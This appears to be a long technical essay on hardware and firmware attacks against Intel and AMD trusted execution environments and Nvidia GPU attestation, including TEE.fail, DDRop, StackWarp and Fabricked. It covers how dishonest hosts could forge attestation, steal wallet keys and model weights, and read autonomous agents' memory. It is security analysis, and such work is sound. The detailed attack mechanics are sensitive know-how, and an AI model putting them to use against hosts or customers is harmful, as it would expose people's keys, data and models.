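Intel and AMD servers now use deterministic encryption for memory. The processor encrypts each piece of data using a key and the data's address, so a word stored in two places looks different in each. But the same word in the same place always produces the same ciphertext until the key changes. If a trading program writes either "buy" or "sell" to one spot in memory, an eavesdropper sees only two ciphertexts there and can tell which is which once a single trade becomes public.

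Signing keys can leak in a similar way. To make an ECDSA signature, a common type of digital signature, a program picks a secret number that it uses only once. Suppose the number is 256 bits long and the program handles it 4 bits at a time. Four bits have 16 possible values, so the program prepares a table of 16 entries and makes 64 look-ups in it. Well-written programs read the whole table at every look-up, so that an attacker timing the cache, as TDXRay does, cannot tell which entry the program needed. But the program still has to store the chosen entry somewhere, and if it uses the same location each time, only 16 different ciphertexts will ever appear there.

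Suppose the eavesdropper has worked out which ciphertext stands for which entry. The first four look-ups might look like this, with the ciphertexts shortened:

| Look-up | Ciphertext on the wire | Matching entry | Bits of the secret number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7C E1 | 9 | 1001 |
| 2 | 04 B8 | 2 | 0010 |
| 3 | 7C E1 | 9 | 1001 |
| 4 | D3 5A | 15 | 1111 |

After 64 rows, the eavesdropper has all 256 bits without having decrypted anything.

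An attacker who has the one-time number can then calculate the permanent signing key, as CyberInsider explains in its account of TEE.fail. The two are related by the equation s × k = h + r × d, where k is the one-time number, d is the signing key, h is a hash of the signed message, and r and s make up the public signature. The two sides need only leave the same remainder when divided by a fixed, very large number. The only unknowns are k and d, so anyone who learns k can solve for d. In a toy version with 17 as the divisor, suppose k = 4, s = 10, h = 5 and r = 3. Then 3 × d must leave the same remainder as 40 − 5 = 35, which is 1, and the only number below 17 that works is d = 6.

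Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report in *Poster*, a conference summary of TEE.fail, that watching Intel's software sign one quote was enough to extract a key.

### Two attacks for under $1,000

WireTap came first and worked on older servers. TEE.fail extended the method to the servers that chipmakers sell for confidential virtual machines today.

| | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|
| Type of memory | DDR4 | DDR5 |
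| Intel processors | Third-generation Xeon | Fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon, Xeon 6 |
| TEEs attacked | Intel SGX | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| Equipment | Under $1,000 | Under $1,000 |
| Time | Under 45 minutes | Three minutes |

The information about the processors comes from Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025), and the timing for WireTap comes from Briefly's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. Schneier (2025) calls TEE.fail a three-minute attack in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*.

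The low price was the main surprise. Earlier estimates had put the equipment at about $170,000, a figure that Chuang and colleagues trace to Membuster, an attack from 2020. In *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, Lee, Jung and colleagues used Membuster to record the unencrypted addresses on the wires and learn which parts of memory an enclave was using. Operators of TEE-based networks often argued that such attacks needed a laboratory and expensive instruments. The TEE.fail team built its interposer with tweezers and simple soldering irons, and bought outdated logic analyzers, which record electrical signals, second-hand. The analyzers were too slow for modern memory, so the team slowed the memory down.

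An attacker needs administrator rights on the server as well as physical access to install the board. Intel requires at least eight memory modules for a server to run SGX or TDX, which with DDR5 means 16 channels, and the team could monitor only one. It therefore changed the operating system to put the data it wanted on that channel. It also forced the data out of the processor's cache and onto the wires, and controlled the enclave's progress so that the recording started at the right moment.

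An operator on a permissionless network already has both. The server may be in the operator's own garage, where nobody will ask why it is open or running slowly. *TEE Anchor* points out that guarded data centers resist these attacks better because somebody has to install the interposer by hand. The attack is therefore a fairly remote danger for a customer of a large cloud company, but an anonymous host can carry it out cheaply.

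### A valid quote from a machine that protects nothing

Intel's attestation depends on a chain of keys. Each server has a certification key, which Intel certifies. An enclave written by Intel holds this key and uses it to certify the attestation key, which signs the quotes. TDX relies on the same enclave as SGX, so an attacker who breaks into it can forge quotes for both. Chuang and colleagues took the certification key from a server that Intel's system rated "UpToDate", its fully trusted status. They could then certify their own attestation keys and sign any quote.

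In the earlier example, a program pays invoices from a cryptocurrency wallet. A dishonest operator with a stolen key starts that program in an ordinary virtual machine, where all its memory is readable. The operator then writes a quote that contains the measurement the customer approved and a public key generated in the unprotected machine. The quote passes every check, so the key management service encrypts the wallet key with that public key and sends it to the machine, where the operator reads it.

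One stolen key can sign quotes for any number of unprotected machines anywhere, and those machines need neither an interposer nor an Intel processor. Keysight (2025) explains that whoever checks a quote cannot tell that it came from a compromised key. The WireTap researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that a thief could "masquerade as genuine SGX hardware" while reading the customer's data.

This is hard to police because an operator can extract the key before joining a network, remove the board, and then present a server that looks normal to any inspector. Targon's rule that a disk key goes to only one internet address would not help, because the unprotected machine could use that address from the start. Its checks every 72 minutes would probably not help either, since the operator could sign a fresh quote each time.

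Chuang and colleagues tested forged quotes on BuilderNet, a system that uses TDX to assemble blocks of transactions for the Ethereum blockchain and handles millions of dollars a month. They showed that a malicious operator could extract BuilderNet's configuration secrets and trade ahead of its users without detection. They also broke into applications that use dstack. WireTap and TEE.fail both exposed private data on Secret Network, a blockchain for confidential contracts.

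The AMD result was narrower but could be just as costly for an agent with a wallet. AMD's newest servers have a feature called Ciphertext Hiding, which stops the hypervisor from reading a guest's encrypted memory but does not stop someone from reading it by tapping the wires. TEE.fail extracted signing keys used by OpenSSL, a common cryptography library, from a confidential virtual machine on such a server. OpenSSL's signing routine is written to resist cache timing, a precaution that should protect a wallet key from TDXRay, but it did not stop this attack. A wallet key is also a signing key, and the operator can try to record it in use each time the agent makes a payment.

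### Borrowing another computer's GPU

Stealing an Intel key does not give an attacker the identity key that Nvidia burns into each GPU, but Chuang and colleagues found that they did not need the GPU key. They took an attestation from an Nvidia GPU in a different computer and presented it as their own. Two applications built on dstack, one for running Jupyter notebooks (documents that combine text and code) and one for chatting with a language model, then passed Nvidia's check while running without any TEE protection.

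The GPU's report shows that a genuine GPU with protection switched on exists somewhere, but not which machine it is attached to. For that, a customer normally relies on the software in the confidential virtual machine, because its measurement identifies a program that sets up the encrypted connection to the GPU before reporting on it. If an operator can forge the measurement, the customer can no longer tell which machine the GPU is attached to.

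Demanding a fresh report, as Targon's validators do, would not solve this problem by itself, because an operator could forward the validator's random number to a protected GPU rented for the purpose and return that GPU's report. A network that recorded the identity of every GPU might detect the same card in two places, but only if both were on that network.

An operator could use forged credentials to steal a valuable model. The model's owner would send the encrypted weights after every check had succeeded, and the operator could decrypt them on a server with ordinary graphics cards.

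### Why the chipmakers will not repair it

The researchers told Intel about TEE.fail in April 2025, Nvidia in June and AMD in August, according to Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*. AMD said on October 28 in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations, because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel wrote the same day that TEE.fail did not change what it had said about the earlier attacks.

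Intel (2025) said its memory encryption gives limited secrecy, and no protection against tampering or replay, when the attacker has physical access, so it would not issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalog of security flaws. Intel advised anyone who relies on a machine to find out how well its owner protects it physically. Owners can help by identifying which certificates belong to their machines.

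Chuang and colleagues reply that permissionless networks are built on the opposite assumption. Such a network admits any machine with a trusted attestation status, wherever it is, and its users rely on the hardware because they do not want to trust the operator.

Both sides describe the situation correctly, but most of the blame belongs to the networks. Intel had published the limits of its design more than four years before WireTap, so networks that promised customers protection from their own operators promised more than Intel did. Still, Intel did little to prevent the misunderstanding. Johnson and colleagues' introduction describes hosting companies that want to tell customers "you don't have to trust us", but the condition under which such a company could read the data appears in a note near the end of the section on memory. The "UpToDate" rating can also mislead, because it doesn't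 indicate who has the server.

Intel told the researchers that no microcode update (a change to the processor's internal instructions) can alter the memory encryption, so it cannot repair the processors it has already sold. Future processors would need an encryption engine that produces a different ciphertext for every write without slowing down hundreds of gigabytes of memory, which Chuang and colleagues consider an open research problem.

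### From redirected addresses to dropped writes

The second group of autumn 2025, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, changed what was in memory. Its attack, Battering RAM, used a DDR4 interposer that cost less than 50 euros (KU Leuven, 2025). Intel's firmware checks during startup that no two protected addresses lead to the same place in memory, so the interposer stays inactive until after the check. The attacker then flips a switch, and the interposer redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls, where the attacker can corrupt encrypted data or replace it with an older version (The Hacker News, 2025). The attack worked on SGX and SEV-SNP. It does not work on DDR5 memory, which receives its commands in a different format.

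DDRop, disclosed in September 2026, gets around that obstacle with an interposer that drops selected writes (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026). The interposer introduces an error into a command so that the memory module discards the command, then suppresses the signal that would have alerted the processor. The old data stays in memory and still decrypts correctly when the processor next reads it, because the encryption doesn't show how recent the data is. The researchers call this missing guarantee freshness.

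The attacker must visit the server once, briefly, to install the board, and can do the rest in software with control of the host's software, including the hypervisor and the firmware that starts the machine. The parts cost $159 per set when the researchers built ten, not counting labor. Unlike the TEE.fail equipment, the board runs at the memory's full speed, so customers would not notice a slowdown. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that the team is releasing the board designs, firmware and attack code, so a dishonest operator could skip most of the engineering.

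De Meulemeester and colleagues suggest that the person who gains physical access to a large cloud company's servers might be a technician, someone who tampers with parts during delivery, or an official with legal powers. On a permissionless network, the operator can install the board before the server goes online.

DDRop affects SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP, but the researchers took it furthest on TDX. There, trusted firmware keeps an encrypted list, the page table, of which physical memory belongs to which confidential machine. When the firmware creates a new part of this list, it first fills it with empty entries. The interposer drops those writes, and entries that the attacker prepared earlier remain in place. They let a confidential machine of the attacker's own reach any physical address in the server. The researchers used this access in two ways:

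- They switched another customer's machine into debug mode, in which the host may read its memory. They could not write the setting directly, because that machine has a different encryption key, so they corrupted it at random. Each attempt had a 50% chance of success. They then copied the memory in readable form and restored the original data. The victim continued running, and its attestation status did not change.
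- They started a machine containing software of their choice and replaced its measurement with that of a trusted program. The processor then issued a valid quote for it. No key had to leave the server.

A stolen certification key works anywhere until Intel learns of the theft and withdraws its certificate. DDRop's forged quotes come from a genuine processor with its own key, so they tie the operator to a particular server, but there is no stolen key whose certificate Intel could withdraw.

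### How much of DDRop can be fixed

TDX has a stronger setting, cryptographic integrity, which stores a check value with every 64 bytes of memory. Intel (2026) gives the check value's length as 28 bits, so data written under the wrong key would pass the check by chance about once in 268 million tries. This setting blocks the debug attack because the attacker can no longer corrupt another customer's data unnoticed. It is available on fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors but is not the default. The operator configures the server, so a customer would need proof that the setting is on.

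The stronger setting does not stop an operator from forging a measurement. The operator changes their own machine under that machine's own key, so the check values are correct. Old data also still matches its old check value.

New firmware might make the published attack harder, for instance by reading a new page table back from memory before using it. That would protect page tables, but an attacker could still drop writes to the rest of memory. A complete fix would restore freshness, which the counters in the PC version of SGX provided and Intel gave up to make protected memory larger and faster. This would require new processors, and operators would still have the old, vulnerable ones.

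### Exposed agents and false assurances

An operator who can forge credentials can see what they are hosting. With a stolen key, an operator could start the scammer's agent that shared a measurement with the bicycle shop's in an ordinary virtual machine. The agent would collect its instructions and wallet key as usual, and the operator could read them. With DDRop, the operator could read the agent inside its confidential machine. Police could do the same with a host's cooperation, although installing the board normally requires switching the server off. They would see what the agent loaded after restarting, but would lose anything it had held only in memory.

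The shop's agent would be just as exposed, and its wallet gives an operator a better reason to spend $1,000. An operator who found a scam this way also couldn't easily report it, because doing so would reveal that they break into customers' machines.

Attackers can also use forged credentials to deceive people who never rent a machine. An outsider could trust the shop's and the scammer's agents to spend no more than $500 a day because the measured code enforced that limit. A scammer with a stolen key could remove the limit, run the altered agent on any computer, and still show a valid quote for the published version. A required monitor would fail in the same way if the key management service released the wallet key to a machine that had never started the monitor.

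These attacks also weaken proofs that no human is involved. tee_hee_he's quote was meant to show that only a program knew the password to its X account. Developers who extracted a key from one suitable server of their own could produce such a quote and still know the password, without joining a network or deceiving a host.

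## StackWarp, Fabricked and later software attacks by the host

In 2026, researchers published at least six attacks on AMD's SEV-SNP that require control of only the host's software, or of that software and the boot firmware. Everybody who runs their own server has that control, whereas copying an Intel attestation key requires an operator to open a server and fit a board. AMD built SEV-SNP to protect customers from anyone with that control, so it has issued fixes for these attacks, but it declined to fix TEE.fail.

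### StackWarp

A running program keeps a stack, an area of memory that holds temporary values and the place to return to after each subtask. A number called the stack pointer marks the top of the stack. If that number is wrong by a few bytes, the program reads the wrong value or returns to the wrong place.

Programs move the stack pointer so often that processors have a shortcut, the stack engine, which keeps a running total of the changes. In *StackWarp* (January 2026), Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues found an undocumented setting that turns this shortcut off on AMD processors from Zen 1 to Zen 5. The setting applies to a whole core. With hyperthreading on, a core runs two programs at once, so the host can change the setting from one half of the core while a customer's confidential machine runs on the other.

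Suppose a program puts two 8-byte values on its stack, which should move the pointer by 16 bytes. If the shortcut is off at that moment, the values reach memory but the pointer stays where it was. When the host turns the shortcut back on, the missing 16 bytes arrive all at once and can disrupt an unrelated step. The researchers could choose the size and direction of the shift, up to 640 bytes, without being able to read the guest's memory. They used it in four ways:

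- They recovered a 2,048-bit RSA private key by spoiling a single signature.
- They logged in through OpenSSH, the usual program for remote logins, without the password.
- They got past the password check in sudo, which gives an ordinary user administrator rights.
- They ran code of their choice in the guest's kernel, the core of its operating system.

The first result relies on an old weakness of RSA. Each key is built from two secret prime numbers, and programs often compute a signature in two halves, one for each prime. An error in one half reveals both primes. With toy primes 5 and 11, the public key consists of their product, 55, and the number 3. The correct signature for the message 2 is 18, because 18³ = 5,832, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 55. If the half for 11 is wrong, the signature might be 8. Then 8³ − 2 = 510, and the largest number that divides both 510 and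 55 is 5, one of the secret primes.

Cryptocurrency wallets mostly use other kinds of signature, so this method would not directly reveal the invoice program's key. The other three would be more useful to a thief. An operator who logs in and then becomes administrator can read whatever the program can. Memory encryption doesn't help because the operator is now inside the guest.

CISPA, where the researchers work, describes the result as the complete takeover of a virtual machine. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* rates the flaw 3.2 out of 10, or 4.6 on a newer scale. Both scales give a flaw a lower score if the attacker needs administrator rights. Every operator on a permissionless network has those rights, so the score is a poor guide there.

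Zhang and colleagues reported StackWarp to AMD on March 24, 2025, and AMD released a microcode fix on July 14. Operators can load it without restarting the server. Turning off hyperthreading also stops the attack.

### Misdirecting AMD's security processor

AMD's chips include a small separate processor, the Platform Security Processor, which sets up the protections, manages confidential machines and signs their attestation reports. This processor fills in a table in ordinary memory that records who owns each page and what the owner may do with it. The hardware checks the table on every memory access to keep the hypervisor from tampering with a guest's pages.

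The security processor reaches that memory through the Infinity Fabric, a network that connects the parts of the chip. *Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)*, from the ETH Zurich group that found most of these flaws, explains that AMD treats the hypervisor and the BIOS (the firmware that starts the server) as untrusted but lets both configure this network. The security processor therefore sends its data through a network that the operator has helped to set up.

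*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) exploited this with a modified BIOS. The network has one set of routing rules for memory and another for devices such as graphics cards. The memory rules were locked, but the researchers could change the device rules, which took precedence. When the security processor wrote the first entries of the table, the network sent them to a device address instead of to memory. The table stayed partly empty, but startup finished as usual.

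The hypervisor could then change the protections itself. The researchers put a customer's machine into debug mode to access its memory, and they also forged attestation reports.

*BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) shows that a related attack can make the security processor write values the attacker chooses. AMD (2026) rates the more serious of the two flaws it exploits 8.5 out of 10 for severity, because that flaw might let an attacker run code on the security processor itself.

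Staleus makes the security processor work with outdated data, without changing the routing. The main processor writes data from its caches back to memory only after a delay. Normally, the network checks the caches whenever the security processor uses memory, so that both processors use the same data. Schlüter and Shinde (2026) found in *STALEUS* that a hypervisor could switch this check off.

As a simplified example, suppose a cache holds a copy of a guest's record that permits debugging. The security processor writes "debugging forbidden" directly to memory, but the cache later overwrites it with the old copy. The researchers used this kind of conflict to turn on debugging in a machine that had passed attestation. They also injected code and biased the guest's random number generator. A program that creates its wallet key inside the TEE depends on that generator, so an operator who biased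 it might be able to guess the key without reading it.

AMD says in *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* that a practical attack would need precise timing. That makes Staleus sound harder than it was in the laboratory, where Schlüter and Shinde succeeded every time without having to step through the guest's instructions.

### Mior and Skyfall

Two more attacks became public in November 2026. Mior, also from ETH Zurich, diverts what the security processor writes during startup, as Fabricked does, but exploits a different flaw. The researchers believe that the security processor reads its entries back to check them, so they sent the entries to a graphics card, which could return the expected values while the real table in memory stayed incomplete.

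According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the team could then read and write a confidential machine's memory in all 1,000 attempts. They also copied a harmless machine's measurement into a malicious one, so its attestation reports described the harmless software. Both tests worked with AMD's Ciphertext Hiding enabled. Mior requires control of the hypervisor and the BIOS, plus a device such as a graphics card, which a host renting out GPUs already has. The team tested only one processor, a Zen 5 model, but considers Zen 3 and Zen 4 potentially affected.

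Skyfall, an attack from ETH Zurich and Google, requires control of only the hypervisor. It can read a guest's data but does not alter it. *SKYFALL*, the researchers' summary, explains that AMD processors use a short hash of an address to guess where in the cache the data at that address is. Two addresses can have the same hash, so a host can pick an address of its own that makes the processor briefly use the guest's data instead. To get that data into the cache, the hypervisor deliberately makes a guest fail to start after the processor has loaded part of its saved state.

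The team recovered a disk-encryption key this way, but made the test easier by changing the guest's kernel to pause while the processor was handling the key. A real operator would have to step through the guest to reach that moment, and a technique for doing so exists.

| Attack | Made public | Hardware | Access needed | What the host gains | Fix from AMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackWarp | January 2026 | Zen 1 to Zen 5 with hyperthreading on | Hypervisor | Logins without a password, administrator rights, an RSA key | Microcode on July 14, 2025 |
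| Fabricked | April 2026 | Zen 3 to Zen 5 | Hypervisor and BIOS | Reading and writing memory, forged attestation | November 26 to December 15, 2025 |
| Staleus | June 2026 | Zen 4 and Zen 5 | Hypervisor | Reading and writing memory, biased random numbers | November 26 to December 15, 2025 |
| Mior | November 2026 | Zen 5; Zen 3 and Zen 4 untested | Hypervisor, BIOS and a device such as a graphics card | Reading and writing memory, forged attestation | Security firmware on August 12, 2026; platform firmware planned for December |
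| Skyfall | November 2026 | AMD EPYC server processors | Hypervisor | Parts of the guest's saved state, a disk key | Microcode on August 12, 2026; platform firmware planned for November |

The dates show when AMD released a fix, mostly to server makers. Those makers then have to prepare a BIOS update, and each operator has to install it.

All five attacks target AMD hardware, whereas Targon and Chutes use Intel's TDX. This doesn't show that Intel's design is safer. Schlüter and colleagues considered examining Intel's equivalent checks but gave up because Intel keeps them proprietary and undocumented. *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Intel disclosed critical flaws in its TDX software.

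### How a host proves that it is patched

An operator who wants to look inside customers' machines can choose not to install the fixes. Customers can detect this because an AMD attestation report includes the version numbers of the microcode and the security processor's firmware. The security processor, not the host, supplies these numbers. AMD also derives the key that signs the report partly from them, so a machine with old firmware lacks the key needed to sign a report listing newer firmware.

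On the EPYC 9005 series, for example, AMD tells customers to guard against StackWarp by requiring a microcode version ending in 51 or higher on the standard models. For Fabricked on the same series, AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) gives a minimum of 5 for the part of the firmware that manages confidential machines. A key management service can enforce both minimums and withhold the wallet key from any host that is below either one. Checking only the measurement would not stop Fabricked, because an unpatched host can forge it.

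There is no safer version to demand against TEE.fail, but AMD does sometimes respond to attacks that need physical access. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) describes an extra defense against one such attack on the security processor, and a field in the attestation report shows whether a machine has that defense.

AMD has not always published the minimum versions that customers need to check against. It published those for StackWarp on February 27, 2026, six weeks after the attack became public, but listed none for the EPYC 8004 series. Its notice on Staleus lists none. The firmware packages that fix Staleus also fix Fabricked and BreakFAST, so a customer who requires the minimum versions for those two attacks will probably get the Staleus fix as well.

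A host with a current version number can also have flaws that AMD has not yet fixed. For almost four months in 2025, AMD knew about StackWarp but had not released a fix, so even a fully updated host was vulnerable.

The customer must also be sure that the machine it checked is the one that receives its secrets. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden on connections that include attestation. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection. In every case, an attacker could make a client that had verified a legitimate server encrypt its data to a compromised one. An operator might exploit this by showing customers a patched server and diverting them to an unpatched one.

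### An agent that chooses its own hosts

An agent that rents its own servers could apply these checks automatically, and more patiently than most human customers. It would ask each host for a report, reject hosts running old versions, and send its keys only to those that pass. It would also have to repeat the check, because an agent that last checked a host in June 2025 would not notice if the operator skipped the StackWarp microcode update in July.

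Somebody has to keep the list of minimum versions up to date. If the list is part of the agent's measured code, the key management service has to approve every change. If the key management service keeps the list, whoever edits it could stop the agent by requiring a version that does not exist, which would shut the agent out of every new host.

A strict agent also has fewer hosts to choose from. AMD released the StackWarp microcode for the EPYC 9004 series in July 2025 but the full firmware package only in December, so an honest operator who waited for a BIOS update could have looked negligent for months. An agent short of money might accept the risk of an older, cheaper host.

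### An investigator with a cooperative operator

Suppose police trace the scammer's agent to an AMD server whose operator will help them. If the host lacks the fixes, these attacks could be more convenient than DDRop, since nobody has to visit the server or install a board. StackWarp works on a guest that is already running, so the police might get into it without losing what the agent holds in memory. Fabricked and Mior interfere with the server's startup, so the operator would have to prepare the host before the agent arrived, or restart it and hope the agent came back.

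If the host is fully patched, the operator cannot usefully go back to older firmware. Doing so would also require a restart, after which a strict key management service would refuse to release the agent's keys. The operator's best opportunity to attack comes just after AMD releases a fix, against an agent that checked its host only once.

The scammer could challenge the evidence by claiming that somebody planted the incriminating instructions, since most of these attacks let the operator change the guest's memory as well as read it. Skyfall avoids that problem, but it recovers only fragments of memory.

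Leaving a host unpatched to help catch criminals also exposes honest customers who have not set a minimum version, just as leaving TDXRay's channel open would expose honest customers. Nobody could tell from the version numbers whether an operator was doing this or planning to steal the bicycle shop's wallet key.

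## Secret Network and dstack: what a dishonest host can steal

Between 2022 and 2025, researchers extracted Secret Network's most valuable secret three times, each time by a different method. Secret Network is a blockchain whose contracts work on encrypted data, so strangers cannot read its users' balances or payments. Its validators, the operators who process transactions, run the contracts inside SGX enclaves. Every enclave holds a copy of the same master secret, called the consensus seed.

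*How Stuff Gets eXposed*, published on SGX.Fail by the researchers who broke the network's security in 2022, explains that the enclaves derive a private key from the seed. Anyone can use the matching public key to encrypt a payment. Each validator's enclave decrypts the payment, updates the balances and encrypts them again for storage. All validators have to arrive at the same balances, so they all need the same key. A thief who takes the seed from one validator can therefore read the data of the entire network.

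### A cheap PC and the whole history

On August 9, 2022, researchers published ÆPIC Leak, a flaw in some Intel processors that exposed leftover data, including data from enclaves. Fixes for such flaws usually reach users through BIOS updates, which computer makers had taken almost two months to release after earlier flaws. To give the makers time, Intel's attestation service kept accepting unpatched machines. Intel planned to start rejecting those machines on March 7, 2023, but later moved the date up to November 29, 2022.

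The SGX.Fail researchers bought a PC with the flaw and followed Secret Network's ordinary instructions for adding a node. Their enclave received the seed and stored it on disk, encrypted so that only an enclave on that machine could open it. When the enclave opened the file, they used the flaw to read the seed. They did this on both the test network and the main one, and proved it by signing a message with a key derived from the main network's seed. They say they destroyed what they had taken from the main network.

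A thief with the seed could have decrypted every private transaction since the chain began, because anyone can download a blockchain's full history. The thief could not have used the seed to create or move coins, but could have stolen the secret authentication keys that some digital collectibles carried in their private data.

Secret Network (2022) says the researchers reported the problem on October 3. A day later, the network's developer, SCRT Labs, invalidated the access keys that nodes needed for attestation, so no new nodes could join. An upgrade on November 2 ejected the vulnerable machines and deleted their secrets. SCRT Labs also restricted new nodes to server-class hardware and began work on a way to change the seed.

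None of this could protect old transactions from anyone who had already copied the sealed file. The thief had to join the network before October 4, which took no special skill, but could extract the seed offline at any later time.

SCRT Labs was nevertheless confident that no data had leaked. Fewer than 5% of the network's nodes were vulnerable. Only about 20 vulnerable machines had joined since the flaw became public, some of them the researchers' own, and SCRT Labs traced nearly all the others to known participants. But SGX.Fail points out that an attacker could have used a healthy node to pass the seed to a vulnerable machine without leaving a record on the blockchain. SCRT Labs called this theoretically possible but not plausible. The researchers' advice to treat past transactions as possibly exposed is safer, since reading old data with a stolen seed leaves no trace.

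In a 2022 analysis of the incident, Phala wrote that the network's secrecy had depended entirely on its least secure nodes.

### The seed again, with and without a forged quote

SGX.Fail also describes using a forged quote against PowerDVD, a program that plays Blu-ray discs on PCs. PowerDVD's maker accepted outdated machines because few customers update their BIOS. The researchers used an older flaw to extract attestation keys from one such PC, then ran the program's key-fetching code outside SGX. The maker's service accepted the forged quote and sent them the keys for decrypting discs.

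In 2025, the WireTap team used this approach on Secret Network's test network. They used an attestation key copied from a server's memory traffic to pass off an unprotected program as a genuine enclave, and received the seed. According to Secret Network, the researchers explicitly assured it that they had taken nothing from the main network. SCRT Labs stopped admitting new nodes, drew up a list of trusted ones and changed the seed, in case somebody else had found the same technique.

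Changing the seed gives limited protection. Secret Network (2026) explains in its roadmap that enclaves still need previous seeds to decrypt older data. A thief who breaks into an enclave after a change might therefore find the old seeds there too.

In TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues obtained the master key without forging a quote. They got it by watching the memory of a Secret Network node and extracting a private key that belonged to the node's own enclave. They could have used their stolen Intel key instead, but they wanted to show that protecting Intel's attestation software would not be enough. After WireTap, SCRT Labs had said it was exploring several repairs, including hardening that software.

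SCRT Labs replied that neither data nor funds were at risk. Secret Network described TEE.fail as an extension of WireTap to newer processors, against which it already had defenses. It added that its separate business of renting out confidential machines used only servers in certified data centers, where it considered such an attack effectively impossible. The reply is reasonable about outsiders, who could no longer join with a forged quote, but it does not address dishonest validators already on the trusted list. Such a validator could tap its own server's memory without forging anything.

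### dstack workloads that ran in the open

dstack, which Phala's machines use to run ordinary containers, does not need one master secret in every customer's machine. Chuang and colleagues still got a notebook and a chat application built on it past Nvidia's GPU check while both ran unprotected.

A dishonest host in that position could read everything the customer typed into the notebook and every prompt and answer in the chat. It could also steal the weights of a private model. Agar warns that some providers attest only the CPU and leave the GPU outside the protected area. The forged setup was worse than this because the customer had asked for proof about the GPU and received it.

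Phala (2025) called TEE.fail a reminder that attestation alone does not prove where a workload runs, but also told its cloud customers that they remained fully protected. Both statements can be true only if Phala knows where its machines are and who can physically open them.

In a separate security update, Phala planned for dstack's operating system to check at startup that the GPU's confidential mode is on. This would catch a host that had left it off, by mistake or to save money, but would not stop a host with a stolen attestation key.

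In the update, Phala also proposes revoking a program's measurement if somebody extracts a certificate key from a running machine. This would lock out honest copies of the same program along with the stolen credentials, and the customer would have to release a new version. An operator who got the first key by tapping memory could then attack the new version on the same server.

### Wallet keys and weights

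An agent's wallet key is its easiest secret to steal and the quickest to use. It is usually 32 bytes long, and nobody can reverse a payment made with it. The passwords and API keys for the agent's accounts are just as small but less dangerous, because the company behind each account can cancel them if somebody notices the theft.

Weights are worth stealing only if they are not already public. An agent that runs an unmodified open model has no secret weights to steal, and an agent like tee_hee_he, which sent its prompts to an outside service, doesn't keep weights on its host at all. The risk falls mainly on companies that rent machines to run models they have trained or retrained themselves.

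A retrained open model may contain little secret information. Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026), in *Kraken*, point out that a common method, low-rank adaptation, changes only a small set of weights, so a thief who has the public model needs to steal only that set. Suppose one layer of the public model contains a table of 8,192 by 8,192 weights, about 67 million numbers. The method keeps this table as it is and stores the changes in two narrow tables, which might measure 8,192 by 16 each. Together they hold 262,144 numbers, about 0.4% as many as the original table.

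A large private model is not much harder to steal than a wallet key. At 2 bytes per weight, a model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes, but the owner sends it to the host encrypted, and the encrypted file sits on the host's disk. The operator lacks only the 32-byte decryption key. An operator who can forge an attestation quote can get that key as easily as a wallet key. Limits on outgoing traffic would not help, because the operator already has the file.

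An operator who cannot get the key today can keep the encrypted file and wait, as an attacker on Secret Network could keep the sealed seed. If the key leaks later, the operator can decrypt the file. The owner can change the key for future copies but cannot re-encrypt the copy the operator saved.

### Reading weights from the hardware

Researchers have also taken weights directly from hardware, mostly from machines without confidential mode. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) summarizes two such attacks. Hermes recorded the traffic between a processor and a GPU and reconstructed a neural network from it without loss. TunnelS copied the GPU's memory through the same connection during idle moments, without interrupting the model. Nvidia's confidential mode encrypts that connection and blocks the host's ordinary access to GPU memory, so neither attack should work unchanged against it.

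Even in confidential mode, the H100 keeps model weights unencrypted in its memory chips. Jain and colleagues say the same of Blackwell, whereas *Confidential LLM Inference* reports that Blackwell encrypts its memory. An attacker would have to probe the chips or get past the GPU's firmware to steal the weights, and Jain and colleagues do not demonstrate such a theft. Their defense scatters the weights around the GPU's memory so that a raw copy is hard to reassemble. It assumes a trustworthy operating system and hypervisor, so it could not replace a TEE on a stranger's host.

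In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) attacked from a program that shared a GPU with its victim. They used Rowhammer, reading nearby rows of memory so often that stored bits flip, to change the table that controls memory access. This gave them access to the whole memory of an RTX A6000 card. They read weights from a running language model and, in a separate test, recovered a secret cryptographic key in 44 of 1,000 attempts. The card's error correction was off, as it was by default at two cloud companies they checked. They list the attack's effect on confidential mode as unknown.

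*Kraken* measured electromagnetic radiation instead. It extracted weights from a two-layer network running on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia computer, using a probe held next to the chip. It also picked up signals from a language model on an RTX 4090 from a meter away, through glass, but describes that work as exploratory. Recovering billions of weights this way would be a far larger task.

None of the three cards has a confidential mode. Having one might not help much against a radiation probe, because the GPU would still compute on unencrypted weights.

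Ciphertext can itself leak secrets. A timeline by Unmitigated Risk lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights by observing ciphertext. WireTap and TEE.fail later exploited the same kind of weakness. None of this work demonstrates the theft of a large model from a GPU with confidential mode on. An operator who wants to steal such a model would do better to forge an attestation quote and request the decryption key.

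### What it costs to spread

An agent that runs on many hosts is harder to switch off but easier to steal from. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* explains that adding operators makes false results easier to detect, because one honest host running the same calculation is enough to expose them. It also makes secrets less safe, since any dishonest host that holds a secret can leak it.

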